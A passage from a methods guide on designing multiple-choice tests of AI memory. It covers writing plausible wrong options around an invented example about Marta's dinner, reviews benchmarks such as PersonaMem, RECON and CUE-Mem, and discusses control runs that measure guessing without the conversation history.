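The quickest way to get wrong options is to collect the guesses a model makes without the conversation history. In the invented screening of Marta's question, the model guessed work, illness, travel or a full restaurant. These all sound reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the conversation, so a system that fabricates its answer will tend to choose one of them. The most common guess can be too tempting, though. A system with a faint but correct memory of a choir may still choose the more likely explanation, and the item then measures its confidence as well as its memory.

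Wrong options that use true details from elsewhere in the same history catch a different mistake. Marta's train was late, but the delay made her miss a dentist's appointment and had nothing to do with the dinner. A system that remembers the late train and the dinner, but not which event the delay affected, may choose the train. *MemOps* lists attaching information to the wrong target among the failures that a single accuracy figure hides.

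When a fact has changed, its old value makes a good wrong option. Suppose Marta plans a dinner for Friday, then moves it to Wednesday, and the question is "On which day will the dinner take place, according to Marta's latest message?" The correct answer is Wednesday, and offering Friday as an option helps detect a system that stored the first plan but missed the correction. The question can't mention Friday, because a reader could then rule it out without remembering the conversation.

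Many of the wrong options in PersonaMem, the benchmark introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), are based on outdated facts about the user. The benchmark has more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions each. The user sends a new message, and the model picks the best of four replies. Only one fits the user's current situation, while the others use outdated or irrelevant information. For example, if a user who loved Italian food later prefers Mediterranean food, a reply that assumes the old taste is wrong.

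A wrong option should be believable to someone who doesn't know the user, and the way PersonaMem generates its users helps with this. For each topic, a language model lists 20 hobbies that people generally find attractive, then assigns ten to the user's likes and ten to the dislikes. A reply that gets the user's tastes backwards would therefore still be reasonable for someone else. However, the language model makes the "random" assignment itself, so it may well give users hobbies that fit a stereotype.

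Wrong options based on facts about another person test whether the system links each fact to the right person. If Marta's brother once skipped a family lunch for football practice, "Her sister had football practice" is a fair wrong option for the dinner question. A memory system that saves short notes without names, such as "missed family meal, football", could easily choose it. The two situations have to be similar enough for the swap to make sense.

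Finally, a near miss is an option of the same type as the key that differs in one important detail. "Her sister had a hospital shift" is a near miss for the choir rehearsal, since both are her sister's commitments. It catches a system that has kept only the gist, such as a summary that records only that the date clashed with her sister's schedule. The tester has to decide how close the option should be to the key. "Her sister had a choir concert" would test finer detail, but Marta may have used "rehearsal" and "concert" loosely, so even a reader with the full transcript might hesitate.

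### Marta's item in full

The finished item has the stem "Why did Marta move her sister's birthday dinner?" and these options:

- A. The restaurant was fully booked.
- B. Her sister had a choir rehearsal.
- C. Marta's train was running late.
- D. Her sister had a hospital shift.

The correct answer is B. Option A is a likely guess, C comes from the missed dentist's appointment, and D is the near miss. All four are sentences of five or six words, and none gives more detail than the others.

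Work was the most popular guess in the screening, and a hospital shift is a kind of work, so option D attracts pure guessers as well as systems that kept the gist. Option C is probably the weakest, because a late train usually delays a dinner by an hour rather than moving it to another day. It would be even weaker if the stem said Marta brought the dinner forward by two days, since nobody knows about a late train that far ahead. If hardly anyone chooses C without the history, the dentist's appointment itself would be a better option.

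The tester also has to check each wrong option against the conversation history. If Marta mentioned in passing that the restaurant was full on Friday anyway, A is no longer plainly false. If her sister is a nurse who often swaps shifts to make time for family dinners, the tester should recheck D too.

A tester can learn little about what went wrong from a single wrong choice, because a system that is only guessing will pick each wrong option some of the time. Patterns across many items are more useful, provided the tester has recorded where every option came from. The figures below are invented and assume 400 items built like Marta's.

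| Option chosen | Without the history | With the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 26% | 61% |
| Detail from another event | 22% | 21% |
| Likely guess | 28% | 6% |
| Near miss | 24% | 12% |

If the system's wrong answers were ordinary guesses, they would split in the same proportions as the wrong answers in the middle column, and details from other events would make up about 12% of all answers. They make up 21%, and with 400 items that difference is far too large to be chance. The system evidently keeps much of the history but mixes up its events. Its developers should look at how it links facts, and giving it more storage probably wouldn't help.

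### RECON's editing rules

RECON, the benchmark that Moharir and colleagues built from invented investigations, has unusually detailed rules for wrong options. It has 24 case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens each, and 392 of its questions have six options and a single right answer. A program drafts the options, and a language model then improves the wrong ones under instructions that amount to the following:

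- Leave the correct option unchanged.
- Replace generic wrong options with plausible alternatives from the same case.
- Give all options a similar length, register, structure and level of detail.
- Don't write a wrong option that a reader could refute from the stem alone.
- Use the vocabulary of the case file.
- Make every wrong option credible to a careful reader who has not seen the case.
- Vary the wording across questions that share a template.

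For each wrong option, the model must also give a reason and name one failure from a fixed list. Sample questions from five of the six tasks illustrate these failures.

| Task | Mistakes behind the wrong options |
|---|---|
| Putting an evidence trail in order | Reversing it, leaving out or dismissing the middle steps, adding a step from another trail, relying on the last step alone |
| Finding what falls when evidence proves unsound | Ignoring the problem, discarding too much, picking the wrong conclusion |
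| Resolving a conflict between witnesses | Trusting a witness for speaking first or for holding a professional role, calling both right or equally credible, crediting evidence to the wrong side |
| Working out what would have happened otherwise | Ignoring what depends on what, shifting the event in time, expecting the same event with other conclusions, claiming nobody can tell |
| Finding which event came first | Wrong person, wrong kind of event, wrong order |

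In the sample from the sixth task, the options are simply the full names of six suspects, with no failures attached.

Most of these are reasoning mistakes, and only a few would apply to Marta. A step from another trail resembles the late train, and ignoring the unsound evidence resembles sticking to an outdated plan. For a plain memory test, labels such as "wrong event", "old value", "wrong person" and "gist only" would be more informative.

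The rules apply to almost any memory test, but telling a language model to follow them isn't enough. In the sample about an evidence trail, the key lists ten steps, half of them with times. Four of the five wrong options are single sentences, one of which dismisses the middle steps as "procedural filler". A reader without the case file could discard those four and choose between the key and the fifth wrong option, which gives the same trail in reverse. The question about the phone signal and the alibi check breaks the rule about the stem, because four of its options name neither event. In the question about the list of suspects, the form of the options doesn't reveal the key.

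RECON also offers a hint about how wrong options affect people who have the evidence. When annotators saw only the passages that supported each answer, their majority answer matched the key on 86.5% of 200 questions. For another 60 questions, Moharir and colleagues also included passages about the competing people and events that the question referred to, and the majority matched the key on only 63.3%. Reviewers attributed 19 of the 22 misses to annotator error and the other three to ambiguous questions. The two samples had different mixes of tasks, so the extra passages may not explain the whole gap. Still, an oracle-evidence run that leaves out the passages behind the wrong options may make a test look easier than it is.

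### CUE-Mem's constraints

CUE-Mem, by Hu and colleagues, is closer to everyday conversation. Its 20 simulated users chat with an assistant in text, photographs and voice messages, and some facts about them appear only in the background, as an object on a shelf or the sound of chopping vegetables. All 2,674 questions have four options. Three of the four tasks have an answer in the history, and each has its own constraints:

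- **Entity Recall** covers concrete facts, such as a relative's job. Every wrong option must describe the same attribute at the same level of detail as the key, and none may also be true of the person or thing in question.
- **Long Pattern** covers habits. The wrong options are plausible habits from the same area of life, and a reader must not be able to eliminate any of them by length or type alone. The stem may not quote the habit.
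- **Personalized Recommendation** has the model choose something the user would like. At least two wrong options must belong to the same class of product or activity as the key but differ in a way that matters to this user. Options such as "all", "none" and "uncertain" are not allowed, and the recommended item must not appear in the history.

For example, the options in the habit question about cooking are a microwaved frozen meal, a meal kit with measured portions, fresh ingredients stir-fried at home, and a delivered takeaway. Each is an ordinary way to get dinner, so the reader needs to know this particular user to pick the right one.

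The Entity Recall constraint is the most useful one for Marta's item. If the key includes what her sister was doing that evening, at least some of the wrong options should too, with the same amount of detail. "Her sister had a hospital shift" is detailed enough, unlike "Her sister was busy."

### Wrong options that are also true

A second correct option makes a question unfair to a system that remembers everything. This mistake is common in tests of personal memory, where the right answer is often just the best of several acceptable ones.

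Jiang and colleagues had three annotators check 90 PersonaMem questions, all about the same simulated user. The annotators judged the intended answer correct in 97.8% of cases, but better than every other option in only 90%. So about one question in ten may have had another option that was at least as good, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The annotators also agreed less on this point than on the others, as one would expect when the options are whole replies and choosing the best is partly a matter of taste. Taste matters less when the question asks for a fact from the conversation, such as why Marta moved a dinner.

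A language model can do some of this checking. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, generated 400 four-option questions to study when models search the web. A second model scored each option separately for correctness from 0 to 10, and a question was kept only if the intended answer scored at least two points higher than every other option. Separate scoring matters because a model that sees all four options together can pick the best one without flagging that another is also acceptable.

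For a memory test, the scoring model needs the history, or at least every passage that mentions the people and events in the options. It should score each option as an answer to the stem. "Marta's train was running late" is a true statement about Marta, so a model that checks only whether she said it will wrongly reject the item. The two-point margin is also rather lenient, since an item would pass with a score of 10 for the correct answer and 8 for a wrong option. A maximum score for wrong options would be sensible as well.

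An older study suggests keeping people involved in checking the options. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, trained a model to detect correct options in English reading tests. On its original type of test, it caught 73% of the correct answers, and 80% of the options it flagged were correct. On a second set of exams, these figures fell to 66% and 62%. Current models are much better at reading comprehension, but they still have to find the relevant remark in a long history, and missing it would make a second true option look false.

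A related problem arises when one option includes another. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) describes an exam trick in which students choose an umbrella term that covers the other correct options. "Her sister had another commitment" would cover both the choir rehearsal and the hospital shift. A guesser would have good reason to choose it, and the answer would arguably be right.

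### Keys that stand out

The key is often longer than the wrong options because its author took care to make it accurate. Models also tend to write longer keys. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found length mismatches so common that they told their question-writing model to make the wrong options match the key in length. Extra detail can also give away the key. If B were "Marta's sister had a choir rehearsal for the spring concert," it would sound like something a real person had said, while the other three options would sound like guesses.

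A program that always chooses the longest option can detect the length problem. On a sound test with four options, it should be right about 25% of the time. With 200 items, anything between about 19% and 31% is consistent with chance. The same check is useful for the shortest option, because testers who know about the problem sometimes overcorrect. Level of detail is harder to measure, but one remedy is to have the same person or model rewrite all four options together, so that the correct option isn't the only one in the user's own words.

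If the tester builds every wrong option by changing one part of the correct answer, it will share more features with the wrong options than they share with each other, and a reader can find the correct answer by counting shared features. Some of the published CUE-Mem examples seem to have this fault. One question asks for the picture that matches a woman's place of work, and the options are child counselling, a pediatric clinic, an obstetric ultrasound and an adult clinic. Two options involve children and two involve a clinic, but only the pediatric clinic, the correct answer, involves both.

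Another example asks where a user likes to study:

| Option | By a window | In a library |
|---|---|---|
| Window facing a brick wall | Yes | No |
| Tree-view library corner (key) | Yes | Yes |
| Window seat in a café | Yes | No |
| Interior library desk | No | Yes |

Again, a reader who chooses the option that shares the most features with the others will be right. The right answer can also be the one that shares the fewest. In a question about a new hobby for a keen calligrapher, the options are digital brushwork, seal carving, pottery painting and spray painting. The right answer is seal carving, the only one that doesn't involve painting or a brush. Hu and colleagues filter out questions that models consistently answer without the history, so these examples passed such a check. The filter can easily miss a fault that makes a right guess more likely but not certain.

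Marta's item has a mild form of the same problem. Options B and D both begin with "Her sister had", so a guesser might infer that one is the key and the other imitates it, and narrow the choice to those two. A good fix is to write near misses for wrong options as well, so that in some items the similar pair is two wrong options, such as "The restaurant was fully booked" and "The restaurant was closed for repairs". If the tester chooses at random which two of the four options are similar, the pair will include the key in half the items. A guesser who always picks from the pair will then be right in half of those items, or 25% of all items, which is the same as chance.

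How common an option is in ordinary text can also give the key away. Zotos and colleagues give the example of Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, where Paris stands out because people write about it much more. For science questions from university exams and a public question set, they searched large text collections using the options without the stem, then counted how many of the retrieved passages were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the most common option scored up to 9.0% above chance. Wrong options written by language models often showed a similar pattern to those written by experts, so using a model to write them doesn't solve the problem.

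In a memory test, the bias may well be the opposite. The tester has picked facts that are hard to guess, so the key will often be the most unusual option. Someone who knows how the test was made could choose the choir rehearsal for that reason alone. At least one wrong option should therefore be about as unusual as the key, such as "Her sister had a fencing lesson".

### Options that look familiar

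Borrowing wrong options from the history has a cost, because a model may choose one just for having seen it before.

One type of PersonaMem question has the user ask for something new, such as a restaurant they haven't ordered from before. The right reply must suggest something absent from the history. With histories of about a million tokens, the four models that Jiang and colleagues tested chose correctly 11% to 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models probably pick the wrong replies because those mention things the user has talked about. They may also be matching the user's known tastes without accounting for the request for something new.

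In CUE-Mem's fourth task, the stem contains a false premise, the right answer is that the information isn't in the history, and one wrong option repeats something true about the user. When the user had stated that fact openly or shown it clearly in a photo, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 51.6% without the history to 16.7% with it. When the fact appeared only in the background of photos or recordings, which the written captions often missed, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 71.5%. So seeing the true fact in the history probably made the wrong option attractive.

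This is a real memory failure, and a tester may want to catch it. But a question is worse if the correct answer is the only option that comes from the history, because a system can then find it by familiarity alone, whatever the question is about.

In EventQA, a test from Hu, Wang and McAuley's *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), the model reads a whole novel, then sees up to five consecutive events and chooses what happened next from six options. GPT-4o extracted the true events from the book and generated the five wrong ones, which has the advantage that all six options are in the same model's words. But if the wrong events are invented, a system that could only tell whether an event occurs in the novel would score 100% without knowing the order of events. Real events from other chapters would make better wrong options, because the system would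 then need to know which event came next.

If *m* of the options come from the history, including the correct one, a system that recognises familiar details but can't connect them to the question will be right about one time in *m*. Marta's item has two such options, the choir and the train, so this system would score 50%. If all four came from the history, it would score 25%, the same as random guessing.

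Question writers can rarely find three other details from Marta's life that would each explain a change of date, and forcing in details that don't fit would produce options nobody would choose. A reasonable compromise is to draw at least two wrong options from her history wherever it allows, and to report separately on questions that have no such options.

Familiar options can also help a system search. In RECON's tests of systems that search stored text, Moharir and colleagues added the answer options to the search query. In Marta's case, the query would include "choir rehearsal", which could help the system find the right passage even if the stem alone would have missed it. Including the late train would also bring up the missed dentist's appointment. Anyone who publishes a multiple-choice memory score should state whether the system saw the options before searching.

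### Wrong options written by a model

Language models make it easy to write thousands of wrong options, but the options tend to resemble one another. Raina and colleagues explain that if two options mean the same thing, a reader can eliminate both with one piece of information.

When each question has only one right answer, wrong options that mean the same thing can give it away. Suppose the wrong options for Marta are that the restaurant was fully booked, that it had no free table and that it couldn't seat the group. Since these can't all be right, the reader can rule them out and choose the choir rehearsal. If only two of the four options mean the same thing, the reader can rule out both and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

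*Assessing Distractors* measured this resemblance with a model that estimates whether two answers are equivalent, and measured plausibility as the share of probability that a reading model assigns to the wrong options. On English exams for learners, that share was 11.9% at lower-intermediate level and 40.9% at advanced level, where the wrong options were also slightly more diverse. These 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest. They are also partly circular, because a model that assigns more probability to the wrong options will get more questions wrong.

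The reading model in that study was given the passage. In a memory test, it makes sense to measure plausibility twice. The wrong options should together receive a large share of the probability when the model has no history, ideally 75% with four options, and almost none when it has the relevant passages. These measurements correspond to the two conditions at the start of this section.

A stronger experiment keeps the questions and changes the wrong options. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained a model to write wrong options and used it to replace the existing ones in MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge. They ran 21 models on both versions, each with and without worked examples. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points on average, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.99).

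This is good evidence that a model can write wrong options at least as difficult as the usual ones. It is weaker evidence that these options preserve model rankings, because the models tested ranged from near-random guessing to about 80% accuracy, and almost any reasonable set of options would rank them correctly. Two memory systems that differ by three points could still swap ranks. The test also covers academic knowledge rather than facts about one person's life.

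Byun and Choi also use entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. If *p* is the probability of each option, entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With four equally likely options, the entropy H is 2 bits, the maximum. If one option has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, H drops to about 1.36 bits, the same as for about 2.6 equally likely options. The tester should calculate H without the conversation history and look for values close to 2 bits.

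Entropy doesn't show which option the model prefers. It can be 1.36 whether the model favours the key, because the item gives the answer away, or a wrong option, because the item misleads the model. Reports therefore have to include the probability of the key as well as the entropy.

Experts and good models are only moderately good at judging which wrong options look most plausible, so their judgment can't fully replace these measurements. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, tested this using records of which wrong options students had chosen on computer science questions, typically with hundreds of students per question. Given two wrong options, GPT-4o identified the more popular one only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A smaller model that they trained for the task reached 67.5%, which they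 describe as comparable to human experts.

Neither models nor experts are very good at predicting what other people will find plausible. It is better to write more wrong options than the item needs, perhaps eight, give them to models that haven't seen the conversation history, and keep the ones they choose. Lee and colleagues' results give some support for writing extras. They added three machine-written options to each question's existing ones, and on average 1.45 of the new options ranked among the three most plausible. Their own imperfect model ranked the options, so the exact number doesn't mean much.

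A question can be easy to guess even if its options pass every check of wording. Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote half of their questions about news that, as far as they could tell, appeared after the tested models were trained. Without web access, the five models declined to answer 43% to 77% of these questions, but when they answered, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, far above the 25% expected from random choices. The models presumably answered the easier questions, so their accuracy would have been lower if they had been forced to answer all of them.

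In one of the paper's examples, the question is which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a particular day. Indian markets normally quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so a reader who knows this can answer without having seen the news. Better wrong options wouldn't help, because the clue is in the question itself.

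## Measuring how much can be answered without the history

The tester has to run the finished test with part of the input missing to find out how easy the items are to guess, because reading them closely won't show this.

### What each control run leaves out

The table shows what the model would receive for Marta's item. The accuracy figures are invented examples for a test of several hundred similar items, each with four options.

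| Run | What the model receives besides the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test | The question and whatever the memory system kept | 74% |
| No history | The question | 31% |
| Options only | Nothing | 27% |
| Another user's history | The question and a stranger's conversations | 30% |
| Passage removed | The question and Marta's history without the choir remark | 42% |
| Oracle evidence | The question and the choir remark | 93% |

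The guessing floor in this example is 31%. It will rarely fall far below 25% with four options, whereas Feng and colleagues measured floors under 3% with free-form questions.

Testing the model on the options alone helps to explain a high score without the history. If the model scores 40% with the question and options, and 39% with only the options, the correct answer stands out from the wrong ones and the options need rewriting. If it scores 25% with only the options, which is chance when there are four, then either the question hints at the answer or the fact was likely enough to guess without the history.

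An options-only run can't replace the no-history run. *MedQA-MM* (2026) audits medical questions that come with images, which play the same part as the history in a memory test. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with the options alone. A tester who had run only the options would have missed most of the guessing that was possible without the image.

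Giving the model another user's history tests whether it matters whose history the model has. A long prompt full of chat may change how a model answers, even if none of the chat is relevant. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) uses a fixed shuffle to assign each user another user's history. A harder version pairs users so that their profiles are as similar as possible overall.

In *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on social understanding in videos, a Qwen model did about as well with another person's history as with none. It answered 82.5% of 40 memory questions correctly with the right history, 42.5% with no history, and an average of 45.0% with three random mismatched histories. With so few questions, the true difference between the last two scores could be anywhere from about −3 to +9 points. The score without any history is a bigger concern, because it is just over half the score with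 the correct one.

The stranger's history can also mislead the model. If the stranger is a nurse who often mentions hospital shifts, the model may pick a wrong option because it resembles that history. A score below the no-history floor would then suggest an unlucky pairing of history and question, and wouldn't mean the items are harder to guess.

### Why removing the passage is the most direct check

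A system can beat the no-history floor by a wide margin without remembering the fact a question asks about. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) shows this with simple arithmetic. Suppose some users give ratings around 2 and others around 4, and each user's rating goes up or down by half a point depending on whether the item has some feature. A system with no history predicts 3 every time and is wrong by one point on average. A system that has learned only each user's average rating halves that error, but it predicts the same rating for every item, so it can't tell which of two items a user would prefer.

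The same thing can happen with Marta. Suppose she often mentions her sister's singing lessons and concerts. A system that has lost the remark about the dinner but retained the fact that the sister sings will probably pick the choir rehearsal. The no-history run can't reveal this, because it leaves out the singing too. A run with another user's history can't either, unless that user also has a sister who sings.

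Removing only the remark about the dinner leaves the singing lessons in place. If the system still picks the choir rehearsal, its answer didn't depend on the remark. The question, options, model and nearly all of the history stay the same, so any consistent drop in accuracy across many items must come from the missing passages. In the invented table, the system gains 43 points over the no-history floor, of which 32 depend on the passages and 11 come from knowing the user in general.

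The tester has to remove every trace of the fact, including the assistant's reply ("I hope the rehearsal goes well") and any later mention. The memory system then has to process the edited history from the start, because a summary written earlier may still mention the choir. Replacing the removed text with an irrelevant exchange of similar length keeps the history about the same size.

The tester can avoid the heavy computation of rebuilding the memory for every question by removing the evidence for several questions at once. With 20 questions about one user, the tester can make two copies of the history, remove the evidence for ten questions from the first copy and for the other ten from the second, and build a memory from each. The tester then asks each question using the memory built without its evidence. This works as long as the passages for different questions are unrelated.

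A tester can also change the remark instead of deleting it. If the edited history gives a hospital shift as the reason, the right answer becomes D. A system that relies on the passage should switch to D, while one that guesses from the sister's singing will stay with B.

Qing and colleagues use a related procedure to choose their questions, which are meant to need evidence from several conversations. They remove about half of the relevant conversations in two random steps and have a model answer at each stage. Two other models compare the answers, and the question stays in the test only if both judge that the answer got worse at each step. This is a good way to drop questions that don't need all their evidence. However, at least one relevant conversation always remains, so the procedure can't be used for a fact like Marta's, which she stated only once. It also relies on one model's answers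 and doesn't show whether the memory systems being tested used the evidence.

### Evidence that the search missed

RECON, by Moharir and colleagues, contains a comparison that looks like a removal run. For systems that search the case file, they checked whether the search had returned every entry needed for each question. The systems answered 20.6% of questions correctly when it had (782 questions) and 1.3% when at least one entry was missing (632 questions). For the dedicated memory systems that could be checked this way, the figures were 16.7% and 4.3%.

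The 20.6% and 1.3% come from different questions, so some of the gap might remain even if the systems received the missing entries. A system is more likely to miss an entry when a question needs ten than when it needs two, and a question that needs ten is probably harder to answer even with all of them. The 1.3% also doesn't measure how well the systems would score by guessing, because many of the questions aren't multiple-choice, and the search-based systems declined to answer nearly half of all questions.

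Moharir and colleagues intervened in the other direction, by removing text the model didn't need. For the 782 questions where the search had found every needed passage, they kept only those passages, and accuracy rose from 20.6% to 36.1%. Two models averaged 17.8% with the whole case file and, as mentioned earlier, 38.4% with only the relevant passages. Each of these comparisons uses the same questions, so the gain comes from the change in input.

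CUE-Mem, by Hu and colleagues, tested Qwen3.6 on facts that appear only in the background of photos and recordings. The model scored 25.7% without the history, 38.3% with a written version of the full history, and 80.8% with oracle evidence. So most of the questions are answerable, but the model recovers little of the evidence from the history.

But the oracle evidence in that run was the text from which the photos and sounds had been generated, and text makes a detail such as a plant at the edge of a picture much easier to notice. A related model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 81.5% with oracle evidence as text and 65.8% with the original photos and recordings. An oracle run should therefore present the evidence in the same form that the memory system received. Otherwise, some failures to see or hear will be counted as memory failures.

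### Two filters for guessable items

Both CUE-Mem and RECON drop items that models can answer without the history, but they set the bar differently.

| | CUE-Mem | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Models used | 2 | 3 |
| Attempts per model | 3 | 1 |
| An item goes if | All six answers are right | At least two models are right |
| Items dropped | 525 of 2,380 | 190 of 1,604 |
| Accuracy without the history afterwards | 23% to 32% | 5.7% |

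The CUE-Mem total leaves out questions whose right answer is that the history doesn't contain the information, because they are exempt from the filter. The remaining questions all have four options. RECON's floor is lower partly because RECON mixes several question formats, including some that require an exact number.

CUE-Mem's filter is lenient, since an item stays in the test even if one model guesses correctly every time, as long as the other never does. Hu and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Each model will usually have given the same answer on all three of its attempts, so the six attempts are close to asking each model once.

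If both models had guessed at random and independently, they would both have been right on about one item in 16, or about 150 items. They were both right on 525, so many of the original questions must have been guessable. Adding those 525 to the roughly 28% of remaining questions that the models still get right gives an estimated floor before filtering of about 44% of the original 2,380.

RECON's filter needs only two models to agree, but it has a different weakness. RECON told the models to abstain unless they could determine the answer with confidence, and it counted an abstention as a failure to guess. A model that could have guessed correctly may therefore have abstained, leaving the item in the test. It is better for a filter to require an answer.

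### Why the floor is too low for the filtering models

Moharir and colleagues measured RECON's floor with the same three models that had filtered the questions. They call the result "a downward-biased floor by construction", because the filter kept only the questions these models mostly got wrong.

An example with a fair test shows the size of the bias. Suppose two models guess at random on 1,600 questions with four options. Each gets 400 right, and both are right on 100. The filter removes those 100, which leaves each model with 300 right answers out of 1,500, or 20%. The removed questions were no easier than the rest, yet the floor for these two models is now five points below chance. A third model that guesses at random on the same 1,500 questions will still get 25%.

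CUE-Mem has the same bias, since Hu and colleagues evaluated the same two models that filtered its questions. Its floor of about 28% should be compared with the floor of a fair test put through the same filter, which would be nearer 20% than the 25% expected from chance. A third model might score anywhere from about 28% to 44% without the history, depending on how closely its guesses match those of the first two. A stronger model might score even higher.

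A published floor, the score a model gets without the history, can't be carried over to a new model. Anyone who tests a new model should also run it on the same questions without the history and report both scores. If the test needs to filter out questions that can be answered without the history, it is best to use models that won't be evaluated.

The comparison is also fair only if the model is equally likely to guess with and without the history. In CUE-Mem, Qwen3.6 with a memory system called MemoryOS answered 2.7% of questions about concrete background facts correctly, against 23.8% with no history. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain the lower score. Most likely, the model found no answer in its memory and didn't choose an option, whereas without a history it guessed. If so, the 23.8% is the wrong baseline for the 2.7%.

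### What the options give away

Models can often find the right answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of how everyday situations continue.

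They considered several explanations. One was that the models had seen the benchmark during training and memorised the answer letters. To test this, they gave the models the question with four blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times. Accuracy was rarely better than the baseline, so there was little sign that the models had memorised the letters. They also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. This usually worked less well than showing all the options together, which suggests that the models compare the options.

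HellaSwag's score may be high because differences in writing style could reveal the right answer. It was the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. This is another reason to reword all four options together.

More recent work has found similar results with newer models and other benchmarks:

- Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that all 12 of their models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.
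- *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% on MMMU-Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options, without the image or the question. It also warns that options written by language models seem to make the problem worse.
- Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every word of the question with a placeholder. Three small open models averaged 58.0% on HellaSwag and 40.5% on ARC, but only 26.7% on CommonsenseQA, which is close to chance.

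Song and Park also tried the reverse, keeping the question and replacing the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%, which shows how much a multiple-choice score can depend on the wrong options.

A prompted model may miss some cues. *Answer Matching* notes that a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 23% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) when prompted with only the options, and scored higher after training on the task. A tester with several thousand items could train a small model on the options of half of them and test it on the rest. If it scores well above chance, the options contain a pattern, even if nobody can identify it.

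### Is it cheating to work out the question?

Models sometimes answer correctly without the question because they work out what it must have been. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the models' written reasoning and found that the models sometimes relied on crude cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they didn't.

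They argue that this second kind of success is less worrying, because the model still uses the knowledge the test is meant to measure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, makes the same distinction. It has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, to separate items with a crude cue from items where the models inferred the question.

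That is reasonable for a science exam but not for a memory test. A model that sees only Marta's four options may well infer that somebody moved an appointment and that the question is why, but this involves no memory of Marta. Any accuracy above chance without the history weakens the evidence of memory, however good the reasoning behind it.

The written reasoning is still useful for repairing items. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, and correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also fitted the question about heat-producing reactions, the model picked the glass bottle. This is only one example, but a tester can do the same with any item that models get right from the options.

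A model that scores well when it sees only the answer options may not use the same cues when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to test this and found no sign that 12 models relied on such shortcuts when they had the full question. That is reassuring for rankings on knowledge tests but less so for memory tests, because a memory system that has lost the fact has no better basis for choosing an answer than the cues.

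### Models that invent the same things

When a language model invents the history, another model may guess the same details even if the options have no flaw.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested this with questions that have no true answer. They asked 13 models from four families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects and to mark one option as correct. The models wrote half of the 8,840 questions directly from the subject. For the other half, they first wrote a paragraph about the made-up concept and then a question based on it. Models then answered each other's questions without seeing the paragraph.

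Each question had four options. The models got 54% of the direct questions right and 86% of those based on a paragraph, excluding questions they declined to answer. On the direct questions, they usually did best with questions from their own model family. Three of the researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models.

The 86% is more worrying, because a synthetic memory test is made in much the same way. A model writes a text and then a question about it, and another model has to answer without the text. But carelessly written options probably explain part of the score. For most of the models that wrote questions, the right answer was the longest option in over half of the paragraph-based questions. Always choosing the longest option would still have scored well below 86%, so there must have been other patterns too.

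A smaller experiment used short stories, which are closer to a test about someone's life. One question asked what message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket, and the options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code (the correct answer) and a heartfelt apology. The models scored 54% on questions written directly and 58% on questions written from a story they hadn't seen. Writing the story first made much less difference here, but both scores are still more than double the 25% expected from guessing.

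These are 2024 models, and newer ones may guess each other's inventions more or less often. Moharir and colleagues ran a related test on RECON, whose case files were narrated by models from four families. They compared each model's accuracy on files from its own family with its accuracy on the others. The differences were +1.3 points for GPT-5.1, +13.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −5.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, none of them statistically significant.

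With only 24 case files, that test could easily miss a real advantage, as the 13-point difference suggests. It also addresses a different risk, because a program had chosen RECON's facts, leaving the narrators little to invent, and the models being tested could read the case file. CUE-Mem's estimated floor of 44% before filtering is perhaps more relevant. A DeepSeek model proposed many of the facts about CUE-Mem's users, and models from two other families could guess a good share of the answers. Either shared habits among the models or cues in the options would explain that.

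A tester who uses generated histories should include the model that wrote them in the no-history run, since that model may well guess best. The tester should also shuffle the answer options. When Zhou and colleagues kept the options in the order the question-writing model produced them, that model's accuracy on its own direct questions rose by as much as 10 points.

### Recognising the exact words of a book

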